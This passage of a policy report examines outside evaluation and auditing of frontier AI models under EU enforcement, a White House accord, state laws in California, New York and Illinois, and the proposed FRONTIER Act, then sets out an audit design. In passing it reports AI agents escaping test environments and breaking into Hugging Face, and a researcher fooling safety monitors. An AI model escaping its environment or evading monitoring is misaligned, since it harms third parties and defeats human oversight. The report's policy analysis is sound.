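The Commission's rules of procedure, in force since 10 August 2026, cover how providers must give the Commission's evaluators access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can see its file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic complained that it had not received a detailed written explanation.

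The AI Office can also learn of problems that a provider has not reported. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, it has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, and has 60 outside scientists to advise it. The Deployment Safety Board could have used such a channel when Microsoft bypassed it in India.

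The AI Office held technical discussions with providers in the first year. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after launch. More than 30 companies received requests about their training data. A provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can face the same maximum fine as for other breaches.

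Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

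Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that no fine or finding of a breach had followed by October. Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said formal investigations could follow.

The break-ins also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Some legal experts think it generally does not. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during tests but would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that view, the Act would apply only after the harm. The Code's signatories go further, promising to assess risks throughout development and to use or sell a model only if the risks are acceptable. But the full assessment, with outside evaluators,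 is due only before the model goes on the market or after certain major changes.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Of the cases here, only the European arrangement fixes the criteria, the timing and a sanction in advance. The AI Office fits Bovens's definition of a forum well, because it can question a provider, judge its answers and penalise it. The main weakness is that the provider chooses the evaluator, defines the tiers used to judge the result, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

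The Model Report must explain why the provider chose its evaluator and how the evaluator qualifies. This would expose an obviously bad choice, but not a preference for the more lenient of two good firms. A provider could also choose not to invite back an evaluator that had caused it trouble, a problem the staged release board proposed at Stanford was meant to prevent. The AI Office can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, which gives providers some reason not to choose too lenient a firm, but as far as is publicly known, the Office has not yet done so.

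Providers can also change their own tiers, as long as they record the change and the reason. Some frameworks include "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go further if a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that such clauses were for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. That leaves open what counts as exceptional, and any developer could cite a competitor's release to justify using the clause.

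Much therefore depends on whether the AI Office has enough capable staff to challenge what it reads. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and recruiting as the British institute does, with higher pay and faster hiring. They reported that the existing staff were excellent but few, and constantly busy with urgent deadlines.

### Industry's objections

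Meta's complaint about innovation is hard to assess because the most expensive duties come from the Act and apply to Meta whether or not it signs the Code. xAI's choice is some evidence against the complaint, since the company accepted the chapter that requires outside evaluators and declined the two on transparency and copyright. The Code also lets small companies give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators.

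Developers have better reason to worry about their secrets. The January 2026 taxonomy acknowledges that evaluators who see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Its remedies include on-site evaluation where necessary and evaluator accounts that expire. Banks and drug companies accept inspections under comparable precautions.

A search of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length takes eight weeks, and by then the model may have changed so much that the evaluators' version is out of date. A provider could avoid most of the delay by choosing evaluators before the model is ready and letting them rerun the important tests on the final version. The taxonomy suggests that deeper access can partly make up for a shorter test, because evaluators with such access need fewer samples for a precise result.

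Some evaluators doubt how much these tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to be sure the results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Under the Code, the safety margin should be wider when the evidence is weaker. But there is no agreed method for setting the margin, so a provider can choose a narrow one and still claim to have followed the Code.

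The Commission also faces political pressure from the United States, where most of the affected companies are based. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers regardless. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. The AI Office mostly asked questions during the first four months.

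## The United States: the White House accord and state law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Europe's AI Act. Developers have made promises to the White House, most recently in an accord that six companies signed in September 2026, and three states have passed laws that bind developers. The accord goes further on outside assessment than California's law, the first of the three, but nobody can enforce it.

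### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The commitments fit on one page and consist of four layers:

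1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
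4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The rule about hacking followed that summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments.

Only the external auditor comes from outside the company, and it reports to a committee of the company's directors. The accord gives neither the government nor the public a right to see the auditor's report. The committee could still be an improvement, because its auditor gives it a source of information other than the chief executive, on whom OpenAI's directors had depended.

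In the invented example at the start, the chance of releasing a faulty model was still 29.5% with an outside evaluator, because managers ignored a quarter of the known faults. If a board committee halved that share, the chance would fall to about 18%. This assumes that the evaluator looks for faults in the models, but the accord only requires its auditor to assess the company's controls.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it reaches some of the dangers inside companies that METR warned about in January 2025. But it does not require the outside check to come before a release. Seven companies had earlier promised the Biden administration, in July 2023, "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated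 Press that those promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method.

Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 promises but did not sign the accord. Both have signed the European Code of Practice and so accepted its rule on outside evaluators. Microsoft's absence matters more than Amazon's because Microsoft has its own models as well as products built on OpenAI's, and because its test in India bypassed the only release board that it and OpenAI had.

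### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

| What each company promised | Due |
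|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on whether the company is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The last item is only an aim. The White House wrote that each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by that date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

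Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have not agreed in detail on what an audit must cover, or promised to publish one. The auditor's job is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work, while the December statement calls for an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous work on the models themselves. A company could choose the less demanding interpretation and still claim to have met its commitment.

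None of the six companies appears to have named an auditor for the accord by early December. Anthropic is probably closest, since Accenture and METR already work there as embedded evaluators and the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". But METR has been careful to say that its earlier work was not auditing, and the December statement mentions only an auditor. Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract but not to do much of an audit, since METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report took ten weeks.

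### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law exactly a year before the accord and took effect on 1 January 2026. Before releasing a new frontier model or substantially modifying an existing one, a developer must publish a transparency report. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

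SB 53 requires a developer to disclose any outside assessment but doesn't require the developer to get one. A company that used no outside evaluator can say so and release the model the same day. If an evaluator found something alarming, the company must describe the evaluation, but it can release the model without the evaluator's approval.

The law also gives outsiders other ways to learn about problems. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty when a company breaks the rules, and the law protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models. Insiders exposed the Indian test of GPT-4, so this protection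 may matter as much as the incident reports.

SB 53 may help outside assessment most indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company committed in its California framework to using the accord's external auditor, skipping the audit could breach state law. However, the company writes the framework and can revise it. Lawyers who notice the risk will prefer wording that lets the company decide whether outside testing is needed, because such a commitment is nearly impossible to break.

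Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the law "a step forward" but wanted stronger minimum risk thresholds and technically robust third-party evaluations.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the original bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a stricter rule than California's. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the New York and California laws are very similar in scope and substance to a newer one in Illinois, except that only Illinois requires an audit.

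### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the law's rules on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The fine alone is unlikely to determine whether companies that spend billions of dollars on training comply. The publicity of a lawsuit, or the need to explain it to shareholders, could matter more.

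Annual compliance audits are too infrequent to review every major model before its release. Anthropic made at least three major releases between February and September 2026, and all of them would already be on the market by the time of an audit the following January. The audit could still check whether the company followed its release procedure each time, which METR's tests of single models do not cover.

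### California's rules for the auditors

California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026. They govern auditors, so they address a different issue from the Illinois law.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create a designation for auditors by 1 January 2028. The agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", a term Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues also use in their proposals. Under the statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. The company may pay the auditor at reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This arrangement is weaker than the fund Kalkar and colleagues proposed, because companies can still shop for a lenient auditor.

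The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove an auditor for reasons such as misrepresentation, poor records or weak cybersecurity. Each designated auditor must report every year on its methods and funding, but does not have to report what it found at any company.

The statute expressly does not require anyone to hire one of these auditors, or to undergo an audit, as a condition of developing or deploying a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a "voluntary flexible framework". McNerney also said that it established independent evaluations of AI, but it only establishes who may call themselves a designated evaluator.

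SB 813 gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, an audit under the state's standards is relevant to the case but not conclusive. A company with a clean audit could use it to argue that it had been careful. This is a sensible compromise, since full immunity would make companies look for the easiest auditor, and few would volunteer for an audit that had no legal weight.

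The second law, AB 1405, imposes mandatory rules on auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, or take on a client if they have a business interest that would impair their independence. They must give the client a signed report, and may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

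Developers need auditors for the White House accord by the end of 2026 and for Illinois from the start of 2028. California's criteria for auditors are due the day the Illinois duty begins, and its registry a year later. The first audits will therefore set the pattern for later ones before any state has decided who is qualified to do them.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would combine most of these elements and add a power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had questioned Altman about the Deployment Safety Board in 2024, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds, with the money counted over the previous 36 months:

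| Tier | Threshold | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Disclose how far a third party took part in assessing each new model |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuous assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

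In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A company whose framework requires one biology test before release would pass if it ran one poor test before each release. In the continuous assessment, a licensed verifier must judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. The bill also directs a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write minimum requirements for frameworks.

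The standard for adequacy is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a reasonable principle, but hard to audit. Take a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and one possible catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If *B* is the benefit and *L* the loss, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below

$p=\dfrac{B}{L}=\dfrac{50}{1000}=5\%$

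For example, one verifier might put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and pass the model, while another might put it at 10% and fail it. Neither could prove the other wrong, because there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Real verifiers would have the same problem, and the developer chooses the verifier.

The reporting rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), are much firmer. The verifier must report at least every six months and send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first. The developer then has 14 days to explain in writing how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier has seven days after that to give an opinion on whether the response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Federal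 officials, and state attorneys general who opt in, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad. Nobody had that power when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the November study.

A developer that breaks these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation, or $365 million over a year. The bill also prohibits developers from knowingly making false or misleading statements in their transparency reports.

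A bad assessment would not by itself stop a release. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, deployment or use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed. The Secretary would have to state the grounds and the conditions for lifting the order, and the company could demand a quick hearing and go to court. Anthropic said it received no such detailed grounds for the June restrictions on Claude Fable 5.

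Two of the bill's details could weaken it. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity for the work, so it would never begin if no organisation qualified. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct. Few organisations would take the job without some protection, but this immunity removes one reason to be thorough. A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction.

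The bill is still pending. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its sponsors are rewriting the most disputed clause, which was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws and would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Under the revision that Trahan summarized on 19 November, the federal rules would become a minimum and more protective state laws would survive, but the full text is not out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

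The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The president can still veto whatever they pass, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

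### Disclosed, commissioned or passed

None of these arrangements makes a developer pass an outside assessment before releasing a model.

| Arrangement | Position in December 2026 | Must the developer disclose outside assessment? | Must it commission one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | Yes, by promise |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, if there was one | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Yes, if there was one | No |
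| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Yes, if there was one | Yes, yearly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules due by 2028 and 2029 | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Yes | Yes, if the developer is large |

The accord's main advantage is supposed to be speed, and its deadline for hiring an auditor falls 93 days after its signing. California's SB 53 took effect 94 days after the governor signed it, though it had spent most of a year in the legislature. The Illinois audits will begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. However, a company could leave the accord in less time than it took to join, with no penalty beyond embarrassment. A regulator might be able to act against a company that lied to customers about having an audit, but the accord doesn't create that power.

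The state laws also apply to companies that made no commitments under the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon, if they meet a state's thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws together a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere.

### Self-policing and its critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Business Standard, "almost like a constitution". He said that AI companies should police themselves because he fears China would overtake the United States if safety rules slowed American companies down. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but promised to carry them out regardless.

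The administration also has a practical case for the accord. The companies understand their models better than any legislature does, and can change a control in a week when a new danger appears. The accord covers controls inside a company, where the summer's incidents happened, while SB 53's main disclosures come at release. The accord's broad language could be an advantage, since nobody yet knows which audit methods work and a law could lock in a bad one for years. The June executive order took the same voluntary approach to government testing of cyber capabilities.

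The administration prefers voluntary measures and has tried to stop states from passing binding ones. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which died in the Senate, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents, and would have protected whistleblowers. Seven months later the White House asked companies to promise outside audits, a bigger step than anything in the Utah bill, so it seems to object mainly to compulsion or to state involvement.

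Industry groups object to having many different laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national approach and argues that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar complaint about SB 53. The objection is fair for AI laws in general but weaker for audits of frontier models, because the three state laws are substantially alike and the FRONTIER Act would require an auditor only for companies that had spent $1 billion on AI in three years.

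Critics doubt that companies will report against their own interests. Months before the accord, the White House was considering government oversight of testing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the idea as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The 2023 commitments give this view some support, since three years after companies promised independent testing before release, METR could still test models only with each developer's agreement.

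The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether to use private assessors. Commenting in June on a different proposal for federal testing, it noted that the private profession would have to be built from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, assessment by the government "could be faster and more independent". The federal AI institute's staffing troubles and the government's possible shareholding in OpenAI count against this. But the argument shows that using a private market is a choice, which the accord, Illinois and California have all made without much debate.

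The accord's hardest problem is that its auditors will start work without an agreed standard to audit against. Companies must hire them by 31 December, a month before minimum internal standards are due, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor can still check that a monitoring system exists, that staff read its alerts and that it catches what the company says it catches. METR's researcher fooled the monitors at Anthropic with modest effort, which shows how much such checks can find. But without a shared standard, two auditors of identical systems could disagree on whether missing one bad action in ten is acceptable.

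The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These standards may be useful, since the signatories know most about the technology, but the companies would be setting the standards for their own audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings could also raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development.

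California's agency will also consult engineers from competing AI companies, but it will consult safety experts too and publish the criteria itself. Its deadline is eleven months after the companies' deadline. Until an outside body sets a standard, an auditor who thinks a control is too weak can rely only on its own judgement when the client disagrees, and the client can hire a different auditor the following year.

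## A full design for audits: assurance levels, pre-registration and accredited auditors

By 31 December 2026 each of the six companies in the White House accord must hire an outside auditor, but nobody has agreed what the auditor should do. Researchers have worked on that question for several years, and in 2023 Jakob Mökander and three colleagues proposed three linked audits for language models. The first would examine the provider and how it manages risk. The second would test the model after its initial training and before its release. The third would follow each product that uses the model, because the same model can be harmless in a spelling checker and dangerous in a medical adviser. Auditors would pass on their results, so that somebody checking a product would know what limits the model's auditor had found.

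*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, cites that scheme among the work it builds on. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal" (*The Launch of AVERI*). His co-authors come from universities, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and the safety certifier UL Solutions, and not all of them endorse every claim. Some of their employers could earn money from audits or from insuring companies that pass them, which is relevant to the paper's discussion of the size of the future market.

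### What counts as an audit

An auditor in this design verifies particular claims, such as the amount of computing power used to develop a model, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against standards. Both jobs require "deep, secure access to non-public information", though the lowest assurance level is less demanding than that sounds. Brundage and his co-authors count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first audits, although METR has avoided the word for its own work.

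The auditor would cover four kinds of risk:

1. Intentional misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or fraud.
2. Unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting a customer's files.
3. Information security, including the theft of a model's weights.
4. "Emergent social phenomena", meaning harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

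The co-authors compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. The list covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier systems, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that did no very serious harm. This is a reasonable check against past incidents, but it can't tell us much about dangers that have not yet caused one. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI, because auditors could not easily trace them to one company's conduct.

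American law is narrower. In the co-authors' assessment, the California and New York acts cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partly, and social harms not at all. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An auditor would therefore need the company's consent to investigate emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### Why the auditor examines the whole company

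Like METR in its *Frontier Risk Report*, Brundage and his co-authors would assess companies and not only models, because readers can wrongly apply an auditor's correct finding about one part of a company to the whole. Brundage and his co-authors call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it happens.

A developer runs many versions of its models, and the auditor may see only the safest one. The product can also change after the audit, for example when engineers give the same model a new tool or relax a filter. Safe parts can add up to something unsafe, as when a model refuses a harmful request in one conversation but carries it out in pieces over several. Even if a company guards its public service well, it may protect its model weights poorly, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the service's safeguards.

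The events of 2026 fit this list fairly well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test, which an audit of the public product would not have covered. A configuration problem kept the British institute from checking OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.5.

The auditor would therefore study models, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its chips may have trained a model it has not disclosed. Knowing who writes the internal documents, and what they stand to gain, helps the auditor decide how much to trust those documents.

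A company-wide audit describes how a company generally behaves, but a release decision is about one model. The proposal therefore combines deep governance reviews once or twice a year with extra reviews whenever the company releases a model or has a serious incident.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and his co-authors sort them into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

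| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, chains of thought, a little internal information | Most of what the company states | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and glaring gaps between policy and documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings, training and testing logs, full safety arguments, staff interviews | That the areas it samples are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and policies that staff ignore in the sampled areas |
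| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models completely, detailed computing records, internal discussions of safety | That its monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

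An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it had repeated the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure. The AAL-2 report is much more useful for accountability before a release because it covers the company's conduct as well as the model's abilities.

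AAL-2 still depends on sampling. Suppose a company runs 200 internal systems, and three of them have broken safeguards. An auditor who picks 10 systems at random misses all three with probability

$\dfrac{190\times 189\times 188}{200\times 199\times 198}\approx 86\%$

and one who picks 100 still misses them 12% of the time. A sensible auditor would go straight to the riskiest systems, but then it would rely on the company's list and on the company's description of each one.

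AAL-4 borrows from arms control. The co-authors think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement, when neither would accept the other's word. It would involve several independently chosen audit teams, rewards for employees who report hidden computing, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

In January 2026 the co-authors thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they were unsure of both dates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which could be defined, for example, as those that had produced a system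 within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 probably belong at AAL-1 or just below. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2, but it addressed one question rather than the company's overall safety practices. The embedded team that started in October could go further.

### What can be ready before the model is

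An audit that takes months can't fit between a model's completion and its launch, but much of the work doesn't require the finished model, so the parties can do it during training.

The company and the auditor can first sign a contract, which should settle what the auditor may examine, how fast the company must answer questions, and who resolves disputes. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, the company would promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test questions. It could correct factual errors in the draft at fixed points, and its objections would go into the record. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, by contrast, OpenAI could check the text for accuracy and withhold its approval. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditing standards allow.

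Secure access takes longer to arrange. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. They identify seven security risks in letting evaluators in:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities by outsiders
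- tampering with the model
- a way around its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen login details
- access that persists when it should have ended

They set these against six kinds of access, from asking the model questions to reaching its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. Each combination gets a severity rating. They match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, the theft of METR's key for public models would count as stolen login details, and a key that expired after each project would limit the damage. The ratings reflect the judgement of workshop participants and cover only closed models and private evaluators.

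Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, since a developer that can see the tests can learn to pass them. Brundage and his co-authors want test environments that hide the auditor's questions from the company as well as the company's secrets from the auditor. Trials with Anthropic and the British institute have done this using the software PySyft, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

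Test questions can also stay in a sealed archive, as long as no developer sees them. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a sealed environment. But such archives become outdated, as the British institute's expert-level hacking puzzles did within about a year.

The company can set thresholds early by writing them in pairs. The risk management scheme behind *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* pairs a numerical threshold for danger with one for the safeguard. If the model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguard must reach its own. If it can't, the company stops development or release until it can.

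### Registering the test before running it

Evaluators make many choices that affect a result, such as how to prompt the model, how many attempts to allow and which attempts to exclude. Somebody who makes those choices after seeing the data can steer the answer, even without meaning to. Suppose a dangerous model passes any one reasonable version of a safety test 20% of the time. If the company can run five versions and report whichever it likes, the chance that at least one of them makes the model look safe is

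$1-(1-0.20)^5\approx 67\%$

This assumes that the five versions fail independently. Real tests share weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower but still well above 20%.

Medicine had this problem on a large scale, as drug companies hid evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis, and to get a regulator's approval, before it starts. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts the idea to AI in a six-phase protocol. Evaluators first set out their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan. They file these with a time stamp, either publicly or with a trusted party, before they collect and analyse the data. They then write a final report, which must list and explain every departure from the plan.

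Evaluators may depart from their PREP-Eval plan. The plan lets readers see which results the evaluators planned for and which they came across later. Two of the ten people behind the protocol work at the European AI Office, which could make something like it a condition of a good Model Report. For now, PREP-Eval is a voluntary guide, which Carro and colleagues consider most useful to small and medium-sized teams. Nobody can refuse a product because its developer ignored the plan, as a drug regulator can.

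An evaluator could also cheat by running the test first and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues point out that this is harder if a reviewer can demand changes to the plan. Registering the plan before the model exists makes it impossible. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 existing models, then on 25 March 2026 registered its datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and a description of the future models that would count. It then tested the six qualifying models that came out later. A company and its auditor could do the same for a model still in training, though early versions of the model would give them a hint of the result.

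*Evaluation Cards* (2026) also recommends that evaluators record beforehand how well they expect the model to do. This makes a surprising result harder to explain away. If the plan is sensitive, the auditor could publish only a digital fingerprint of it, which would later prove that nobody had altered the text.

Pre-registration would not have fixed METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR already had a standard rule for cheating and still did not trust the result. A useful plan would also have defined an inconclusive result. For example, if the way cheating was counted more than doubled the estimate, the plan could have treated the test as failed and required the company to supply better evidence before launch.

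### Minimum conditions for evaluators

Evaluators have started to write their own rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, AVERI, the research group Transluce and the think tank RAND among the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite the version of 4 December 2025.

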